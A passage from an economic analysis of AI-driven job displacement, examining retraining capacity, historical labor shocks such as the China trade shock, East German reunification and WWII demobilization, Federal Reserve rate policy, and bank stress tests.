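Many displaced workers would also manage without a course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in highly exposed occupations have an above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, have little ability to adapt. These workers are the most likely to need training, but at 200,000 vouchers a year, it would take about thirty years to reach them all.

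Levy Yeyati tests how the 7.2 percent break-even gain changes with other assumptions.

| Change to the model | Break-even productivity gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Twice the capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the capacity | 9.0% |
| Capacity grows 5 percent a year | 6.5% |
| AI eventually does 25 percent of labor tasks | 3.8% |
| AI eventually does 45 percent | 9.9% |
| Free time is worth 30 percent of lost earnings | 9.5% |
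| Free time is worth 72 percent | 6.1% |

Replacing the queue formula with another of similar shape barely changes the result, which becomes 7.4 percent. With a sixth of the capacity, the break-even gain is 7.6 percent. This is lower than with half the capacity, but only because so many people would already give up in the slow case.

These tests don't show what the bottleneck is. If courses have too few places, governments can pay for more. In an earlier version of the paper, Levy Yeyati argued that countries with better retraining could safely adopt AI faster. If vacancies are scarce, more courses would mainly change who gets the jobs, as job-search help did in France. In the 2012 trial, most people who trained for an occupation did not end up in it, which suggests a shortage of suitable jobs as well as of money.

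### How fast could training grow?

Suppose the federal program aimed to offer vouchers to half of the workers AI displaces in the peak year, and started with 200,000 vouchers when AI had reached 10 percent of its eventual adoption. The program would have to grow by about 40 percent a year for seven years in the slow case, and about fivefold a year for a little over two years in the fast case.

The United States has expanded training quickly before. The GI Bill of 1944 paid for education or training for about 7.8 million veterans over twelve years, when the workforce was less than half its present size. But those veterans joined an economy short of many kinds of workers, and they did not have to compete with a technology that was improving while they studied.

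Finding enough instructors, hospitals that can supervise trainee nurses, and employers willing to take apprentices would be harder than finding the money. Giving a $2,500 voucher to everyone displaced in the peak year of the fast case would cost about $37 billion, much less than the middle estimate of $95 billion for extra unemployment benefits. A rapid expansion would also draw in weaker schools, and people already struggle to choose among more than 75,000 approved programs without comparable data on results.

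Choosing the right occupation to train for would be harder still. In the 2012 trial, people who completed a course typically took about five months. At the peak of the fast case, a tenth of all the automation AI will ever bring would happen in that time. Some trainees would graduate into occupations that had started to shrink after they enrolled. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants in the federal program already go into low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. These jobs may be relatively safe from language models, but a former accountant who moved into one would take a large pay cut.

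Training would be of limited use in the sudden case because many people would be waiting for their old jobs to return. In a hiring slump, a graduate who has never had a job usually doesn't count as a dislocated worker. The adult program accepts anyone over 18, but local areas can give priority to people on low incomes when money is short. Courses also can't replace the experience that graduates normally get in a first job. Apprenticeships can, but they would have to come from the same firms that have stopped recruiting beginners.

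## How did labor markets absorb earlier large job losses?

Three earlier shocks give some idea of how many displaced workers an economy can move into new jobs in a year. Each changed where millions of people worked, and economists have traced what happened to many of those workers.

| | Chinese imports, United States | Currency union, East Germany | Demobilization, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
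| Jobs lost | 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs, or 1.1 to 1.5 percent of all jobs | 3.5 million, or 36 percent of all jobs | About 13 million military jobs, or a fifth of the workforce |
| Time taken | 7 years, from 2000 | 3.5 years, from the end of 1989 | About a year and a half, from August 1945 |
| Public response | Little planned help, but more spending on disability and health | Short-time work, job creation, early retirement and retraining | Unemployment pay, education and home loans |
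| About a decade later | Job numbers had recovered, but most of the original factory workers' earnings had not | Unemployment was around 17 percent | Unemployment was around 4 percent |

### Chinese imports and American factory towns

Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of US spending in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs fell by a third. Factories were also automating, so this doesn't prove that imports caused the fall.

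Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, isolated the effect of imports by comparing places. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They then calculated how much of the growth in Chinese imports competed with each zone's industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ workers in the zone

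Suppose a zone of 200,000 workers has 5 percent of the country's furniture jobs, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion. Its exposure from furniture is $2,500 per worker. A zone that builds aircraft would have much less exposure, even if it had as many factory workers.

A simple comparison of exposure and job losses could still hide the harm from imports, because when Americans want more furniture, imports and American furniture jobs may both rise. The three economists therefore predicted each zone's exposure from what eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, bought from China. If Chinese sales of a product grew in all these markets, the cause was probably a change in China rather than in American demand. They also used each zone's mix of industries from ten years earlier, before employers had adjusted to the competition.

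Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points. Jobs outside manufacturing did not make up for this loss, and the share of people in them fell by an estimated 0.18 points, though that estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero.

*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in manufacturing jobs. The higher figure averages about 286,000 jobs a year. In the fast case, AI would displace that many workers every week at the peak.

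One objection is that the exposed zones may already have been in decline. Economists usually check by testing whether a zone's later exposure is correlated with job losses from before the imports arrived. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) points out that such checks are flawed when they adjust for each zone's 1990 manufacturing share, which already reflects some of the decline of the 1980s. The flaw makes an older decline harder to rule out, but it doesn't show that imports did no harm.

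Comparing zones also can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere, so the national total is less certain than the difference between zones. A similar study of AI could miss most of the damage if AI hurt every region equally.

### Which public payments rose

*The China Syndrome* also measured how government payments changed. These are the yearly increases per resident for each $1,000 of import exposure per worker.

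| Payment | Increase |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mostly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Income support and food stamps | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 |

The estimates for medical and unemployment benefits are imprecise, but the one for disability is not. Disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, which was meant for these workers. Most people who qualify for disability benefits receive them until they retire or die, while trade assistance is temporary.

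Together, these payments replaced only about a sixth of the $549 in wages lost per working-age adult each year. The figures suggest that much of the public cost of displacement by AI could fall on health and disability programs, whose budgets don't depend on layoff forecasts.

### Places recovered but workers did not

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows individual workers from 2000 to 2019, using employers' wage records from 43 states. By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the lost factory jobs in exposed zones, and employment there then grew faster than elsewhere. But the population grew even faster, so the share of people with a job stayed lower than it would otherwise have been.

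Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Most went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. They worked in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants, and about two-thirds of overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third.

Factory workers became less likely to move than similar workers in less exposed zones, though economists had expected them to leave for places with better prospects. Perhaps they couldn't afford to move or didn't want to leave their families. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller raises. By 2019, only those who had started in the best-paid third had roughly caught up with similar workers elsewhere.

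Factories shrank mainly because fewer young people entered manufacturing, not because of layoffs. Autor and colleagues attribute 56 percent of the long-term decline to this drop in entry. To that extent, the China shock resembled the hiring slump, and more than half of the decline would not have shown up in unemployment claims.

### East Germany after the currency union

On July 1, 1990, East Germany adopted the West German mark, and its firms suddenly had to compete with western ones. The government converted wages at one to one, which was far more than most firms could afford, and unions then negotiated raises toward western levels. Customers in the former communist countries preferred to spend their scarce western currency on western goods. East German exports to eastern Europe fell 79 percent between 1990 and 1993, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive.

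Output fell by about a third in two years. Employment dropped from 9.6 million at the end of 1989 to 6.1 million in mid-1993, and public programs were paying for some of the remaining jobs. On average, about a tenth of the original jobs were lost each year, slightly more than are displaced at the peak of the fast case.

At first, official unemployment figures showed only part of this collapse. Firth (1991), in *Shock therapy lays waste East Germany*, reported 787,000 registered unemployed in February 1991, a rate of 8.9 percent. Another 1.9 million people were on short-time work, the same kind of scheme that Germany used in 2020. They had lost around half their hours on average, equivalent to about a million more people without work.

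Over the next two years, the government moved people from short-time work into other programs. At their peaks, public job creation schemes employed about 400,000 people and full-time training had more than 400,000 participants. Early retirement supported more than 800,000.

Some of these programs may have delayed people's return to regular work. The University of Halle's *Labor Market* reports that people who lost their jobs early often found work in new firms and stayed there for years. Short-time work and job creation schemes kept others out of the labor market while new firms were hiring, and by 1992 openings there were becoming scarce. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those who lost their jobs early may have been easier to employ.

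Early retirement reduced unemployment at the time but hurt young people later. Firms had let go of whole age groups from 55 up, so few workers retired in the following years and firms had little need to hire replacements. Ketzmerick (2016) views retraining more favorably and considers it crucial to the transition.

Evaluations of the training found that its benefits took years to appear. *The Curse and Blessing of Training the Unemployed in a Changing Economy* (2007), by Michael Lechner, Ruth Miquel and Conny Wunsch, followed participants for eight years and found that most programs eventually raised employment and earnings. Long courses for men were the exception, because many trained them for construction, which boomed after reunification and then collapsed. Trainees in the fast case would also risk preparing for jobs that then disappear.

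Many East Germans moved, unlike American factory workers. Firth counted 110,000 who went west for work in the second half of 1990 and another 200,000 to 300,000 who commuted. Between 1991 and 2017, about 1.2 million more people moved from east to west than from west to east.

The west also sent money, roughly 4 to 5 percent of its GDP a year in the 1990s. By the end of the decade, average household income in the east was at least 90 percent of the western level after allowing for lower prices, according to Sinn (2002). Pensions and unemployment benefits made up part of this income. But the transfers did much less to protect people's chances of finding a job. Unemployment was still around 17 percent in 2000, more than twice the western rate.

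### Thirteen million people leave the US military

At the peak of World War II, the US government was buying almost half of everything the country produced. When the war ended, its purchases fell by 70 percent within a year. In August 1945, a federal agency warned that 8 million people could be unemployed by the following spring, a rate of more than 13 percent. The actual peak was 4.2 percent, according to Fujita, Ramey and Roded (2024), in *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?*

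The number of veterans grew by 6.1 million between August 1945 and January 1946, or very roughly 280,000 a week. That weekly rate is close to the peak of the fast case, and the workforce was less than half the size of today's. War factories were laying off civilians at the same time.

Part of the explanation is that many people stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by 10 percent between early 1945 and early 1946. In January 1946, a quarter of veterans were neither working nor looking for a job, and almost a fifth of all veterans said they were taking a vacation first.

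Many women also left work, and historians disagree about how willingly. In a 1951 Census survey, half of the women who had worked during the war but not afterward gave family responsibilities as their reason. Only 4 percent said they had lost their job or couldn't find suitable work. But Rose's *Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation during World War II* (2018) argues that employers pushed women out to make room for returning men. Of the women who had worked in war industries in spring 1945, 34 percent had a job the next winter, compared with 74 percent of the men.

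The Cato Institute reports an argument that the unemployment rate might have been twice as high if it had counted women whom discrimination had discouraged from working. Even then, it would have peaked at about 8 percent, well below the forecast.

The GI Bill also gave veterans time to find suitable work. It paid $20 a week, a little less than half a typical factory wage, for up to 52 weeks. In September 1946, about 1.8 million veterans were receiving the payments, but only some 43,000 had used all 52 weeks (*One vet out of eight belongs to 52-20 jobless pay club* (1946)). By 1949, nearly 9 million veterans had collected close to $4 billion (History.com, *GI Bill* (2010)), which works out to an average of about 22 weeks each.

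The education benefits reduced unemployment less than their reputation suggests. About 800,000 veterans were in college in September 1946. If all of them had been unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would have been only 1.4 percentage points higher, according to the Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression*.

Veterans and war workers found jobs mainly because employers wanted to hire them. During the war, households had been unable to buy new cars and appliances, and firms had put off investing in equipment and buildings. When the government cut its purchases, private customers took its place. Fujita and colleagues built a model of this pent-up demand that closely matches the course of the recovery. But the model assumes that people knew from 1940 how the war would unfold, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. It also leaves out interest rates, which were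 far below inflation and probably encouraged people to borrow and spend.

Work histories from a 1951 survey show that 71 percent of people laid off in 1945 and 1946 went straight to another employer. Of 290 people who had lost civilian jobs around the end of the war, 86 percent were working a year later, about four-fifths of them in a different industry. The survey makes the transition look somewhat easier than it was, because it included only people who had worked in 1950. Many of those laid off also had to take a lower-paid occupation, though their wartime jobs had often been unusually good.

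These figures suggest that Levy Yeyati's main assumption, that at most 2.6 percent of the workforce can move into new jobs each year, is too low for a boom. By January 1946, about 5.5 million veterans were in civilian work. Even if all 2.5 million people who were already veterans in August 1945 had jobs, another 3 million, or about 4.6 percent of the workforce, found work in five months.

### What carries over to AI

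The size of a shock was a poor guide to how much harm it did. Chinese imports eliminated little more than 1 percent of American jobs but depressed many workers' earnings for almost two decades, while millions of American veterans found work in a year or two. Three such different cases can't prove that demand for labor explains the contrast, but evidence from other countries supports the idea. Germany and Switzerland also faced Chinese competition but lost fewer factory jobs than the United States because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas that specialized in industries where Chinese imports rose sharply even gained jobs, partly because cheap Chinese components helped their factories.

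The China shock is probably the best guide to how individual workers would respond to AI. Older workers may stay where they are and accept lower pay, or leave work for good, even if new jobs appear nearby. However, the areas exposed to Chinese imports recovered by hiring young people in services, and AI may reduce entry-level hiring in some of those services. AI could also affect office workers in most cities at once, so moving would help less. But if the losses were spread evenly, fewer towns would lose their main employer.

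East Germany is closer to the fast case in speed and in the range of occupations affected. It shows that a government can keep household incomes up when employment collapses, at least if a much larger and richer partner pays. The United States would have no such partner. But AI should make the US economy more productive, whereas East German output collapsed, so the United States could afford large transfers if Congress were willing to tax the gains.

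Demobilization shows that an economy can absorb people at the speed of the fast case, but it had advantages that an AI shock may lack. Everyone knew that the war would end, and Congress passed the GI Bill more than a year before it ended. Most soldiers expected to return to civilian life, whereas an accountant may have planned to stay in the profession until retirement. In 1946, firms had to hire people to meet the extra demand for cars and houses. If AI can do much of the extra work, a similar boom in spending would create fewer jobs.

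## Can central banks offset unemployment caused by AI?

Strong consumer spending helped millions of American veterans find work in 1946. A central bank can encourage spending by cutting interest rates. It needs no new law or caseworkers to do this and won't run out of money, so it avoids the shortages that would slow benefit offices and training programs. But it can cut rates only so far, and a cut does little for workers displaced by AI if the extra spending creates no jobs they could fill.

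### From a rate cut to a job

The Federal Reserve sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Mortgage rates and companies' borrowing costs depend partly on what investors expect the overnight rate to be in the coming years, so they often fall within days of a cut, or before it if investors expect it. Lower rates also tend to raise share and house prices, which makes owners more willing to spend. They tend to weaken the dollar too, which helps exporters.

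Employment is the last thing to respond to an interest rate cut. A family has to choose a house, find a builder and get a permit before anyone hires a carpenter, and the carpenter then has to spend the wages somewhere else. Economists usually find the largest effect on unemployment one and a half to two years after a cut. They disagree about its size, but a reasonable middle estimate is that each percentage point cut from the rate lowers unemployment by half a percentage point.

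This delay matters in the fast case, where displacement would climb from half its peak rate to the peak in about 21 months. If the Fed cut interest rates at the start of that climb, the cut would take full effect only around the peak. In the slow case, the same climb would take almost six years.

### How far the rate can fall

Economists judge a central bank's room to respond to a recession by how much it cut interest rates in past ones. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a 2016 speech that the Fed had cut rates by an average of about 5½ percentage points over nine recessions. The rate is now 3¾ to 4 percent, which the Fed left unchanged in October 2026, according to the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

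| First cut | Starting rate | Lowest rate | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 8.25% | 3% | 5.25 points |
| January 2001 | 6.5% | 1% | 5.5 points |
| September 2007 | 5.25% | 0–0.25% | about 5 points |
| July 2019 | 2.25–2.5% | 0–0.25% | 2.25 points |
| Possible from late 2026 | 3.75–4% | 0–0.25% | 3.75 points |

The Fed therefore has about two-thirds of the room to cut rates that it has used in an average recession. It can't cut much below zero, because people and banks could avoid a charge on their deposits by holding cash. Storing and guarding cash costs money, so the lower bound is somewhat below zero. The European Central Bank cut its deposit rate to −0.5 percent in 2019, but the Fed has never set a negative rate.

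Once the short-term rate reaches the lower bound, a central bank can still push down longer-term rates by buying bonds with money it creates. Its purchases raise bond prices, so new buyers earn a lower return, and rates on mortgages and corporate loans tend to follow. The central bank can also promise to keep the short-term rate low for years. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed when it first bought bonds on a large scale, estimated in 2020 that the two tools together had about the same effect as cutting the short-term rate by three more percentage points. He was judging his own policy and may have overestimated its effect somewhat, but the Fed probably still has enough room to respond to an average recession.

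The Fed's meeting schedule should not be a serious obstacle either. Warsh said its committee would set rates at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, down from eight, and use the other meetings to discuss strategy. But the committee can meet at short notice, as it did twice in March 2020.

### Easing after 2008 and in 2020

During the financial crisis, the Fed cut its policy rate to nearly zero by December 2008, leaving little room for further cuts. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, calculated in 2009 that the Fed would need a rate of about −5 percent by the end of that year to match its past behavior. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and the rate stayed near zero until December 2015.

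To make up for the interest rate cuts it could not make, the Fed bought bonds until its assets had grown from about $0.9 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Fed economists Eric Engen, Thomas Laubach and David Reifschneider estimated in 2015 that the purchases, together with the Fed's promises to keep rates low, had lowered unemployment by 1¼ percentage points, or about 2 million people. The full effect came only in early 2015, six years after the purchases began and too late for someone who lost a job in 2009.

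In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by 1½ points in two weeks. Unemployment still reached 14.8 percent in April, because cheaper loans could not reopen restaurants that states had closed. Low rates helped where people could still spend, especially on houses. By the end of 2021 unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, though reopening and the money Congress sent to households probably contributed more than the Fed did.

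By June 2022, prices were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Economists disagree about how much to blame low interest rates, federal spending and shortages of goods, but the recovery showed that spending can return faster than firms can meet demand.

### When unemployment is not spare capacity

Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, argued in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that AI could bring a similar conflict between jobs and prices. In an ordinary recession, weak sales leave workers and machines idle, which economists call slack. A rate cut brings in new orders, which firms can meet by rehiring workers, without raising prices much.

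Cook describes a different sequence, in which AI raises productivity and the economy keeps growing strongly. Firms reorganize and some workers lose their jobs, while new kinds of work take time to appear, so unemployment rises during a boom. Sales are already strong, and the extra unemployment doesn't mean that firms have spare capacity. If the Fed cuts rates, spending may grow beyond what firms can produce, raising prices while many displaced workers are still looking for jobs. The Fed would then have to choose between higher unemployment and higher inflation. Cook concludes that education and workforce policy may be better suited to the problem.

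Suppose insurers replace 100,000 claims clerks with AI while data center builders can't find enough electricians. Lower interest rates would encourage more building, and builders would bid up the wages of the same electricians. The clerks would benefit only if they retrained, or if the electricians spent their raises on something the clerks could provide.

The inflation risk from rate cuts depends on whether supply can keep up with the extra spending. If AI could supply most of what people wanted to buy, the spending would not raise prices much, but it would not create many jobs either, because AI would do the extra work. Rate cuts would help displaced workers most if people spent the money on things that still need human labor, such as childcare and restaurant meals, and if those workers were willing and able to do the jobs.

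The last productivity boom did not follow Cook's sequence. Output per hour grew quickly in the late 1990s, yet unemployment fell from about 5½ percent in 1996 to 4 percent in 2000 and inflation stayed low. Computers replaced some clerical work, but employers found plenty of other work for people. The economy does not yet fit Cook's sequence, but it may if AI displaces workers faster than computers did.

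### What other central bankers expect

Cook also thinks AI may have raised the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps employment high without pushing up inflation. Firms are borrowing heavily for data centers and chips even at today's rates, so a rate that once held back spending may no longer do so. Barr agrees and adds that households may save less if they expect higher wages. He expects that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

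A higher neutral rate gives the Fed more room to cut, because its policy rate would be further above zero when a recession began. But Cook points out that the neutral rate could fall once the building boom ends, or if more income goes to rich households, which save more of it. The Fed could then have less room to cut just as displacement peaked.

According to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Warsh argued before the inflation of 2026 that AI would let the economy grow faster without raising prices, which might allow lower interest rates. But under Warsh, the Fed raised rates by a quarter point in September, when Warsh put inflation at about 3.6 percent, well above the 2 percent target. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centers for some of the recent price increases, and by November many supported another rate increase.

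Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Warsh set out three possible paths, much like Barr's: widely shared gains, strong growth with higher unemployment (as in Cook's sequence), and disappointing AI investments followed by a slowdown. Warsh didn't say how the Fed would respond to any of them, but lower rates would clearly be appropriate only in the third.

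Other officials have put more weight on jobs. Fed governor Christopher Waller voted against holding rates in July 2025 because the labor market seemed to be weakening. That October, he said that new technology tends to destroy jobs before it creates them. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey told the BBC in December 2025 that AI would probably displace workers as the Industrial Revolution had. Like Cook, Bailey emphasized training rather than interest rates.

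The choice could be harder still because investors have bid up share prices, and firms have borrowed, in expectation of productivity gains from AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, warns that AI is raising the cost of memory chips and energy, and encouraging people to spend before those gains arrive. Raising rates to curb inflation could bring share prices down and leave borrowers in trouble, while keeping rates low to avoid this would let inflation continue.

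### When lost wages become lost sales

All this assumes that spending stays strong, but displaced workers spend less. If shops and restaurants then lose customers and lay off staff, those layoffs are ordinary cyclical unemployment, even though AI started them. The Fed could reverse them by cutting rates, with little risk of inflation because the economy would have slack.

Cheaper borrowing would replace some of the sales lost when firms automate and lay off workers, but firms would still have a reason to automate. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because its former employees also shopped elsewhere. If ten similar firms compete for the same customers, each loses roughly a tenth of the spending that its own layoffs destroy. All ten may therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. The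 paper's remedy is a tax on automation.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a feedback loop much like the one in the Citrini memo, in which firms whose sales disappoint cut costs by automating more. In Chen's model,

change in labor's share of income = new tasks for people − direct replacement by AI − β × shortfall in sales

The last term is the feedback, and β measures how strongly firms respond to lost sales by automating. If new tasks appear fast enough, labor's share never falls. Otherwise it falls and either settles at a lower level or keeps collapsing, depending on how fast AI improves. Leaving out new tasks, which raise the limit, the loop dies out as long as AI's yearly improvement is below

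f × (1 − βc) / (βc)

Here c is the share of wages that workers spend, and f is how readily firms replace people as AI improves. Chen sets c at 0.85, β at 0.30 and f at 0.15. This makes βc 0.255 and the limit 0.15 × 0.745 / 0.255 = 0.44, or 44 percent a year.

Chen simulates AI that improves by 5, 20 or 40 percent a year. At 20 percent, consumer spending is 5 to 12 percent lower after ten years if governments do nothing. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different settings. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 percent of runs demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That 14 percent depends on the range of settings Chen chose, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

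The calibration has serious problems. Chen calls the 40 percent case explosive, but the paper's own formula puts the limit at 44 percent. The paper's proof also has a sign error, so a stronger tendency to replace workers makes the loop more stable. It is also unclear what a 20 percent improvement in AI means. Chen bases the figure on work by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's best-known measure is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which was doubling about every seven months in 2025, or more than tripling each year. By that measure AI passed the limit long ago, yet labor income has not collapsed.

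Several other assumptions make the results severe, as Chen mostly acknowledges. Chen assumes that adoption is twice as fast as in the fast case and that owners spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar of profit, although studies suggest 30 to 40 cents. Chen's wage evidence is also thin. Across 22 occupation groups, pay grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI, but the same was true from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The additional slowdown after 2019 could easily be due to chance.

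The mechanism is still plausible, and we can roughly estimate its size. If displaced workers in the fast case take six months to find a job, unemployment rises by 7.4 million at its peak. If each had average spending and cut it by a fifth, total consumer spending would fall by about 0.9 percent, which is 0.6 percent of GDP. Business investment is roughly 14 percent of GDP, and Warsh estimated in October that it was growing at about a double-digit yearly pace. A year of such growth would add more demand than the workers' spending cuts removed, although some of the money pays for imported chips.

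Cook's account seems the more likely of the two while the building boom lasts. Once it ends, nothing would offset the lost wages, and the case for rate cuts would become much stronger. Chen agrees that cuts are useful, mainly because they help borrowers avoid default, but argues that they can't restore labor's share of income or create new kinds of work.

### Telling the two apart

In practice, both kinds of unemployment would arrive together, and the Fed would have to judge how much of each there was. Barr warns that this could be hard in real time. Official figures appear weeks after the events they describe and are often revised. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that employers had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had first reported. It published no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had prevented the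 household survey. In October 2026 Warsh called conditions for employment "quite positive", and payrolls shrank the next month.

The Fed also has to estimate the normal unemployment rate, the rate at which the economy has no slack. Nobody can observe this rate, so economists infer it from the age and education of the workforce, and from how wages and prices behaved at different levels of unemployment over past decades. Because the estimates rely on decades of data, they change slowly. In January 2012 most Fed officials put the normal rate between 5.2 and 6 percent. By the end of 2019, almost eight years later, their median estimate was 4.1 percent, about a point and a half lower.

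Central bankers have erred in both directions. In the early 1970s many American policymakers thought 4 percent unemployment was normal, but later estimates of the normal rate were closer to 6 percent. Inflation rose, and the economist Athanasios Orphanides argued that they had kept policy too loose. In his account, they saw slack that didn't exist, partly because they had not noticed that productivity growth was slowing.

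After the financial crisis, Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, made the opposite mistake. In 2010 he argued that much of the unemployment came from a mismatch between workers and jobs, and that the Fed could not turn builders into factory workers. By 2012 he had changed his mind and wanted rates kept low for longer. Unemployment eventually fell to 3.5 percent in 2019 without much inflation, so most of the unemployment in 2010 can't have been structural. Officials could repeat this mistake if they blame AI for the next rise in unemployment.

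Job vacancies and inflation are the usual clues to whether unemployment comes from a mismatch between workers and jobs or from weak demand. In a mismatch, employers have many vacancies they can't fill, and they raise pay to attract people. When demand is weak, vacancies fall and inflation slows. AI could make both clues less reliable. Firms that use AI to do the work would advertise fewer jobs even if sales were booming, and cheaper production would slow inflation even if demand were strong. Lenzu argues in a paper on AI and monetary policy that central banks may need to change how they interpret the business cycle for similar reasons.

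### One rise in unemployment, two very different rates

A simple policy rule shows how much the diagnosis matters. John Taylor proposed the original version in 1993, and the Fed has often included this later one in its reports to Congress:

interest rate = r + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) − 2 × (unemployment − normal unemployment)

In this example, r, the neutral rate after subtracting inflation, is 1 percent. With inflation at 2 percent and unemployment at its normal rate, the rule gives 3 percent. Now suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 7 percent.

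| Normal unemployment rate | Rate if inflation is 2% | Rate if inflation is 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Still 4% | −3% | −1.2% |
| Has risen to 5.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Has risen to 7% | 3% | 4.8% |

Given the same data, an official who thinks all the new unemployment is cyclical would cut interest rates to the lower bound and buy bonds, while one who thinks it is all structural would not cut at all. Their prescriptions differ by six percentage points, more than the Fed cuts in an average recession. Taylor's original rule gives unemployment half as much weight, which still leaves a gap of three points.

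The second column uses the figure Warsh gave in September for core inflation, which excludes food and energy. With unemployment at 4 percent, it gives an interest rate of 4.8 percent, which is above the Fed's actual rate. If AI began to displace many workers now, the Fed would probably wait longer to cut rates than it would have in the low-inflation 2010s, even if weak demand was the real problem.

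When inflation is low, cutting interest rates unnecessarily is less risky than failing to cut them when needed. If prices start to rise, the Fed can reverse the cut, although raising rates has drawbacks too, but it is harder to bring back workers who give up and leave the labor force during a long slump. This argument is weaker in 2026, because inflation has been above target for more than five years and another misjudgment could lead people to expect it to stay there.

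The same rule gives the rate cut each case would need if all the added unemployment were cyclical. If displaced workers took six months to find a job, unemployment at the peak of the slow case would be 1.3 points higher, which calls for a cut of 2.6 points, and the Fed has room for that. The fast case would raise unemployment by 4.4 points and call for a cut of almost nine, more than the Fed has even with Bernanke's extra three. If half of that increase were structural, the necessary cut would be about 4.4 points, which the Fed could manage with some bond purchases, but the structurally unemployed would still need something other than lower rates.

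If the job losses were sudden, as in 2020, lower rates could do little until firms reopened. They could still limit further layoffs as people stopped spending, and the Fed could lend to firms and markets that were short of cash.

A hiring slump might not prompt an interest rate cut. Unemployment can fall because people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026, and the rule prescribes higher rates when unemployment falls. Weeks before that drop, many Fed officials had signaled that they wanted to raise rates again.

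## Would banks survive a shock outside their stress tests?

Interest-rate cuts reach households and firms largely through banks, which can pass the cuts on only if they are strong enough to keep lending. The Federal Reserve checks this every year with a stress test, which normally assumes a recession that takes unemployment to about 10 percent. Actual unemployment was above that level in April 2020, and it would be above it in the fast case if displaced workers took a year to find a job.

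### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A bank that has $100 billion in loans and owes its depositors $90 billion has $10 billion of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $4 billion, the shareholders lose that money and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $11 billion, the bank can't pay everyone it owes.

Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans in full and safer assets at less than their value. A company loan usually counts at 100 percent, a typical mortgage at 50 percent and a US Treasury bond at zero. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, or capital ratio for short:

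capital ratio = common shareholders' equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

The legal minimum is 4.5 percent.

To run the test, the Fed sets a path for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and its models estimate what each bank would lose on each type of loan. For many loans the calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

Higher unemployment raises the chance of default. Lower house prices raise the share lost, because the bank gets less when it sells the house. The Fed subtracts these losses from the income the bank would still earn and follows the capital ratio for nine quarters. The lowest point determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines as

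buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with the dividends also measured against risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent and its dividends are worth 0.5 percent, its buffer is 3.5 percent and it needs a ratio of at least 8 percent. The very largest banks need more. A bank that dips into its buffer can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses.

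### Why unemployment stops at 10 percent

The Fed chooses the unemployment path first and fits most of the other variables to it. Its rule is for unemployment to rise by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, and in most cases by more if that would leave the rate below 10 percent. With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, the next scenario would need a rise of about six points to reach 10 percent.

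These numbers come from past recessions. The 2025 proposal, which keeps the rule, counts five severe recessions in the past half-century. In all of them except 2020, unemployment rose by 3 to 5 points, and 10 percent is roughly the average peak. Leaving out 2020 is defensible because banks lost very little that year, and a model fitted to it might predict that mass unemployment does banks no harm. But 2020 was also the only recession in which unemployment jumped within weeks.

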